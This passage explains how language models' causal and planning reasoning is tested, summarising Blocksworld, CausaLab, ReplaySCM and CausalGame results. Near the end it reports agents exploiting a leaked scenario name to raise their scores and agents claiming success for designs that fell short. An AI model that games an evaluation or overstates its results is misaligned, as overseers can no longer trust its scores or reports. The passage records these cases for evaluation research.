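In the central bank's record this is 0.41 × 34.6% + 0.59 × 12.5%, or 21.6%. If a model gives those figures and puts the overall risk at 35%, at least one of its forecasts is wrong. But consistent forecasts don't show that the model has understood the decision. Substituting the risks after an *imposed* decision, 18.5% and 25%, gives 22.3%, which is so close to 21.6% that this check could hardly distinguish the two kinds of answer.

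Asking a model to reconsider can produce caveats missing from its first answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on correlations too weak to support a causal claim. At least 91.7% of the models' answers included this caveat when the prompt had an academic framing, but no more than 18.3% did when it asked for practical advice. After a request to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", the rate rose to between 71.4% and 100%. However, all the scenarios had weak evidence, so a model that became cautious about everything would have done just as well. A user can test for this by making the same request about a well-run randomized trial, where the model should still support the causal claim.

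Reversing the premise is a more direct test. If a model predicts trouble after a rate cut, the user can also ask for its forecast without the cut, since the board needs the difference between the two. The user can then change the reason for the cut. Suppose a computer error sends out the wrong announcement and the bank cuts rates to honor it. The error gives no information about the economy, so a model that had treated the cut as a warning sign should now predict a lower risk of recession. If its forecast and explanation stay the same, it has probably confused what a cut signals with what a cut causes. A placebo premise, such as new furniture in the boardroom, should leave the forecast unchanged.

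Some effects don't reverse, so a user shouldn't expect every pair of answers to be opposites. Parents who have learned to think of lateness as something they can pay for might keep arriving late after the daycare center drops its fine. A model that predicts this and explains why has done better than one that only changes "increase" to "decrease".

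## Plans and experiments

A plan contains a series of what-if claims, whereas a forecast about a single rate cut contains only one. Each step of a plan has to make the next one possible, so one false claim can make the rest of the plan fail. If the rules of the situation are written down, a program can check every claim, so planning can test what-if reasoning without a human judge or a list of acceptable answers.

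### How a program checks a plan

Planning researchers describe a situation as a set of facts that are true at that moment. Each action has conditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, give the example of driving a truck between two cities. The truck has to be in the first city, and a road has to connect it to the second. Afterward, the truck is in the second city and no longer in the first. If s is the current set of facts, taking action a produces

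s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s.

Here pre(a) contains the action's conditions, del(a) the facts the action makes false and add(a) the facts it makes true. A plan is valid if every action's conditions are true when that action is taken and the goal is true at the end.

The best-known practice domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves colored blocks around a table one at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if it is empty and nothing is on top of the block. It can put the block on the table or on another block that has nothing on it. Suppose the blue block is on the red one, and we want the red one on the blue one. "Pick up the red block and stack it on the blue block" sounds right, but the first step is impossible. A valid plan has four steps:

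1. Lift the blue block off the red one.
2. Put the blue block on the table.
3. Pick up the red block.
4. Stack it on the blue one.

Each step is a claim about an intervention, namely what the situation would be if somebody took that action. The task needs no abduction, because the description already lists every relevant fact. Length makes the task hard, because a model that got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 85% of 16-step plans but only 13% of 200-step plans.

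### Early failures on disguised problems

Everyday plans are a poor test of this ability. Valmeekam (2022) noted in *PlanBench* that on commonsense tasks it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or retrieving what it has read. A plausible wedding plan, for example, may be a blend of many published ones, and nobody checks it formally. Blocksworld is a stricter test, but it also appears often in writing about AI. Researchers therefore created Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes the names. In one version, picking up a block becomes "attack" and stacking it becomes "overcome". In another, the names are random strings. Remembered plans then help little, but an ordinary planning program performs exactly as well as before.

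In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 one solved example and 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved 34.3% with the usual names, 4.3% with the misleading names and 2.0% with random strings. A worked example that tracked the situation after every action raised the first two scores only to 35.6% and 9%. People did much better than GPT-4 on problems with the usual names.

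Models that answered without extended reasoning then improved mainly on problems that used the familiar names. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that by September 2024 the best of these models, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but none reached 5% on the disguised ones. Explaining in the prompt what each disguised word stood for raised GPT-4's score only to about 10%.

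The same study tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a fuller account of the evaluation, reports the same pattern for a package-delivery domain. Even among ordinary Blocksworld problems, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers gave it 100 goals that no plan could reach, it labeled 27 as impossible and wrote a complete but useless plan for 54.

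### What newer models can plan

The results of Corrêa and colleagues make those failures history for the leading models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with as many as 477 blocks. They then made a second version of each task, replacing every name with a random string. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a standard program called VAL checked the plans. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved:

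| System | Usual names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 are the only language models in the table that aren't reasoning models. Scorpion Maidu, which won one track of the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. This is far less computing power than the language models used, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more efficient.

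Random names don't help if the model can still recognize the domain. The researchers found from Gemini 3.1 Pro's visible reasoning that it often identified a disguised domain by its structure. For example, it recognized a grid on which an agent pushes boxes as the puzzle game Sokoban. It consistently recognized four domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never recognized the other four (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner).

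In the domains Gemini didn't recognize, it solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under the usual names. In the domains it did recognize, the total fell from 104 to 97, also a loss of seven. If recognition explained Gemini's success, its score should have collapsed in the first group, so this is good evidence that it didn't need to identify the domain. The evidence isn't conclusive, because written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer, and Gemini may have used a familiar method without naming the puzzle it came from.

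GPT-5's losses were less even. In the four domains that Gemini recognized, GPT-5 fell from 73 tasks to 43, and in the other four it fell from 132 to 109. One possible explanation is that GPT-5 has learned methods for famous puzzles and relies on the usual names to find them.

The claim that language models only recite plans is therefore false for these models. The tasks were new, the names were meaningless, and some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. The results are still consistent with a weaker claim, that the models depend on remembered *strategies*. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks, which always works and requires hardly any search. The models also did best in domains with repetitive actions. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved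 23. In Sokoban, where one bad push can permanently trap a box, Gemini solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

To turn a strategy for Blocksworld into a plan for a particular set of blocks, the model still has to work out which blocks are free after each move, and a single mistake makes the plan invalid. People who know a good method for a puzzle also plan this way.

### Learning good moves without learning the rules

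A model can score well on familiar problems and still have a poor grasp of the rules. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (June 2026), Emami, Qiang and Graf trained copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, on thousands of valid plans. Some copies learned from efficient plans written by a planning program. Others learned from random walks, which are sequences of valid but aimless actions. A third group learned from random walks that never returned to an earlier situation.

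To test knowledge of the rules, the researchers stopped each model partway through a plan and listed every possible next action. A model passed if it gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. These are the Blocksworld results:

| Training plans | 3–5 blocks solved | Valid actions ranked first | 6 blocks solved | 10 blocks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient plans | 100% | 9% | 59% | 6% |
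| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without returns | 99% | 36% | 53% | 0% |

In a simplified delivery domain, the copies trained on efficient plans solved 99% of the problems but passed the ranking test only 4% of the time.

Near-perfect scores on three to five blocks are less impressive than they look, because the test problems contained little that was new. Five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways, compared with about 59 million for ten blocks, and the efficient training plans covered 500 different goals.

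The 9% doesn't show that the model failed to learn the rules. Efficient plans never include a pointless move, so a model trained on them learns to give pointless moves almost no probability, even when they are valid. Invalid moves also get almost none, so the ranking between the two kinds is close to arbitrary. Probes of the models' hidden states could distinguish valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly, regardless of how the models were trained. The probes were much worse at detecting which block was on which, the most important fact in Blocksworld. The researchers didn't test whether the models used this information.

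A better score on the ranking test did not lead to better planning either. The copies trained on plain random walks had the best score but solved no problems with six or more blocks, although more than half of their plans contained only valid moves. They had apparently learned which moves were valid but not how to reach a distant goal. Training on efficient plans taught the copies how to reach a distant goal but not which moves were valid. Planning requires both kinds of knowledge, and a model can have much more of one than of the other.

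### Predicting a crystal without understanding it

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues divided planning into finding out which actions are available and what they do, and putting those actions in a workable order. In 2023 they thought language models' broad knowledge gave them an advantage in the first part, but that the models were very bad at the second. The leading models have since become good at ordering actions when the prompt supplies the rules. But broad knowledge helps only with actions somebody has written about, and an agent has to experiment to find out what new ones do.

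*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated laboratory. Its crystals have properties such as temperature and conductivity, and a hidden structural causal model determines how these affect one another and the crystal's resonance frequency. The software generates a new causal model for each case, so knowledge of real crystals doesn't help. An agent sees some earlier measurements and, in most versions, can change one crystal's properties and measure the results. It must then predict the frequency of a different crystal from that crystal's other properties, and write down the causal graph and the equation for frequency.

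GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, worked on 50 cases with six variables each. The graph score is F1, where 1 is a perfect graph:

| Evidence available | Frequency correct | Graph score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 measurements | 92% | 0.47 |
| 5 measurements | 90% | 0.47 |
| 5 measurements and up to 20 experiments | 80% | 0.80 |
| Up to 20 experiments only | 82% | 0.31 |

With 20 measurements and no experiments, GPT-5.2 usually made the right prediction from an incomplete causal graph. Every arrow it drew was correct, and it found all the arrows that point to frequency, with the right equation. It missed about two thirds of the arrows overall, and the missing ones were all between other properties.

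A small example shows why those arrows didn't matter for the prediction. Suppose the true equations are

temperature = 10 + 3 × radiation,
frequency = 20 + 2 × temperature + conductivity.

An agent that has only the second equation can predict the frequency of any crystal whose temperature and conductivity it can read. But it has no reason to expect that raising the radiation by 5 would change the frequency, when in fact the temperature would rise by 15 and the frequency by 30. The final task in *CausaLab* does not test whether an agent can predict the effect of such a change, so GPT-5.2's 92%, though not due to luck, is not a good reason to let the model choose the radiation setting.

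Experiments improved the graph because they show what else changes when one property changes. They did not improve the predictions, which were less accurate when the agent could run experiments in addition to five measurements. That difference is only five cases out of 50, however, and may be due to chance.

Agents also stopped experimenting too soon. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, used only about half of the experiments it was allowed. When it failed, its final equations often contradicted measurements it had already made. Requiring the agent to check its equations against its data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable cases from 48% to 60%.

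### Running the model's causal rules

A test can also require a full set of causal rules and then run them. In Batzoglou's *ReplaySCM* (2026), each variable is either on or off. The language model sees what happened under several interventions and writes a rule for every variable that has causes, such as "Y is on when R is off". A program then applies the rules to interventions the model hasn't seen. The models had no tools and no chance to revise their answers.

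A causal graph can be mostly right and still give wrong answers. When the prompt didn't reveal the order in which variables affect one another, GPT-5.4 scored 0.89 on a measure of which variables influence which, but it got the complete set of influences right in only 28% of the 250 problems. Its rules reproduced both the evidence it had seen and the result of every new intervention in 29%.

Some of these failures were due to the evidence rather than the model. A conventional search program found rules that fit the evidence in nearly every problem, but those rules predicted all the new interventions in only 62% of problems. Different sets of rules can fit the same experiments but give different predictions for the next one. Batzoglou therefore added evidence to 100 of the problems until his searches found no rival set of rules. After that, whenever a language model's rules fit the evidence,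 they also predicted the new interventions, so the remaining difficulty was finding rules that fit.

The models did much better when the prompt supplied a working causal model. They had to write a different one that also fit the evidence and propose an experiment to distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 95% of the problems, though it had found rules that fit the evidence in only 11% of them without a supplied model. This task was easier, since a small change to the supplied rules was usually enough. But the contrast resembles the one in planning, where models do well once somebody gives them the rules.

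### Drones and missing evidence

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent misleading evidence, unlike the crystal laboratory, where the measurements were a fair sample. The agent designs a drone by deciding how strongly to protect each of seven components, including the engine, cockpit and antenna. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches to learn what works. It then submits one design with a short report explaining the choice, and the game tests the design on 1,000 drones. A hidden structural causal model governs the weather, enemy detection and damage.

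MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* describes scenarios in which the agent can inspect only the drones that survive. A working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones whose antennas break in bad weather are more likely to return. Most survivors therefore have broken antennas. An agent may conclude that antennas need more protection, which would keep them transmitting and get more drones shot down. In other scenarios, low-flying drones fail more often because electromagnetic interference happens to be concentrated at low altitude, though the pattern makes better engines seem like the solution.

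Of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average survival rate of 68.0%. A designer who knew the hidden causal model could have achieved 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario, and choosing the protection levels at random gave 52%. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore achieved roughly half of the possible improvement over random choice. More reasoning didn't reliably help; GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its ordinary reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest.

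The gap to the optimum overstates the agents' failure, because the optimum assumes full knowledge of the mechanism, and 200 drones may be too few for anyone to learn it. But the misleading evidence did cause some losses. When the researchers gave agents a balanced sample instead of only survivors, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%.

Language models also graded each session for causal reasoning. To earn credit, an agent had to identify the mechanism and avoid the trap, and only 5% to 7% of sessions did so. Three judges agreed only moderately on these marks (0.61 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), and an agent with the right idea might have explained it badly. The designs are better evidence because they don't depend on a judge. In about a tenth of the sessions with the antenna trap, the agent tried the correct design, a lightly protected antenna, and then submitted a heavily protected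 one. Claude Opus 4.5 did this once after a batch with the correct design had reached 70% survival.

Small batches help explain such reversals. Ten equal batches would have 20 drones each, and a survival rate of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so an agent that relies on survival rates alone can't easily recognize a good design. If the agent understood that antennas attract the enemy, it would have a reason to keep the design after a bad batch.

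The results are consistent with this explanation. Among sessions whose trial designs had survival rates of 75% to 85%, those with full marks for identifying the mechanism did 3.0 points better in the final test than in the trials. The others did 4.5 points worse, as expected if the agents had picked a lucky batch. This is only an association, since agents that identified the mechanism may also have been better in other ways.

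High survival sometimes came from a software leak and had nothing to do with drones. In early runs, the software accidentally revealed the name of the scenario. One agent saw that the name contained "env_shift" and concluded that conditions would change before the final test. On the trials where agents used the leak, survival was 18.5 points higher on average than after the researchers fixed it.

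### When the agent supplies the rules

VAL can confirm that a plan follows from a set of rules, but not that the rules are true. This is a serious limitation when an agent infers the rules from data and then plans with them, though not in Blocksworld, where the rules define the game.

Suppose an agent studies the invented central bank's record, writes down the rule that a cut raises the risk of recession, and produces a plan never to cut. The plan is valid given that rule, so a checker would accept it, even though following it would make recessions more likely. Checking each step more carefully would not help, because the agent made the mistake before it began planning, and getting better at planning would only make it follow the false rule more reliably.

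An agent's claim that it succeeded still has to be checked. In 39 *CausalGame* sessions, agents claimed success with designs that fell clearly short of the target. One agent wrote that it expected survival above 75%, but the result was 50.1%.

An agent could instead list, separately from its plan, the effects it assumes each action will have. A program could then check the order of the steps and test the assumed effects against the agent's existing data. A specialist could look for missing causes, such as the state of the economy before a rate cut. If trials are cheap, the agent could also predict the result of an action it hasn't tried, then try it on a small scale. A drone designer can do this with 20 drones, but a central bank can't cut rates for a small sample of the economy.
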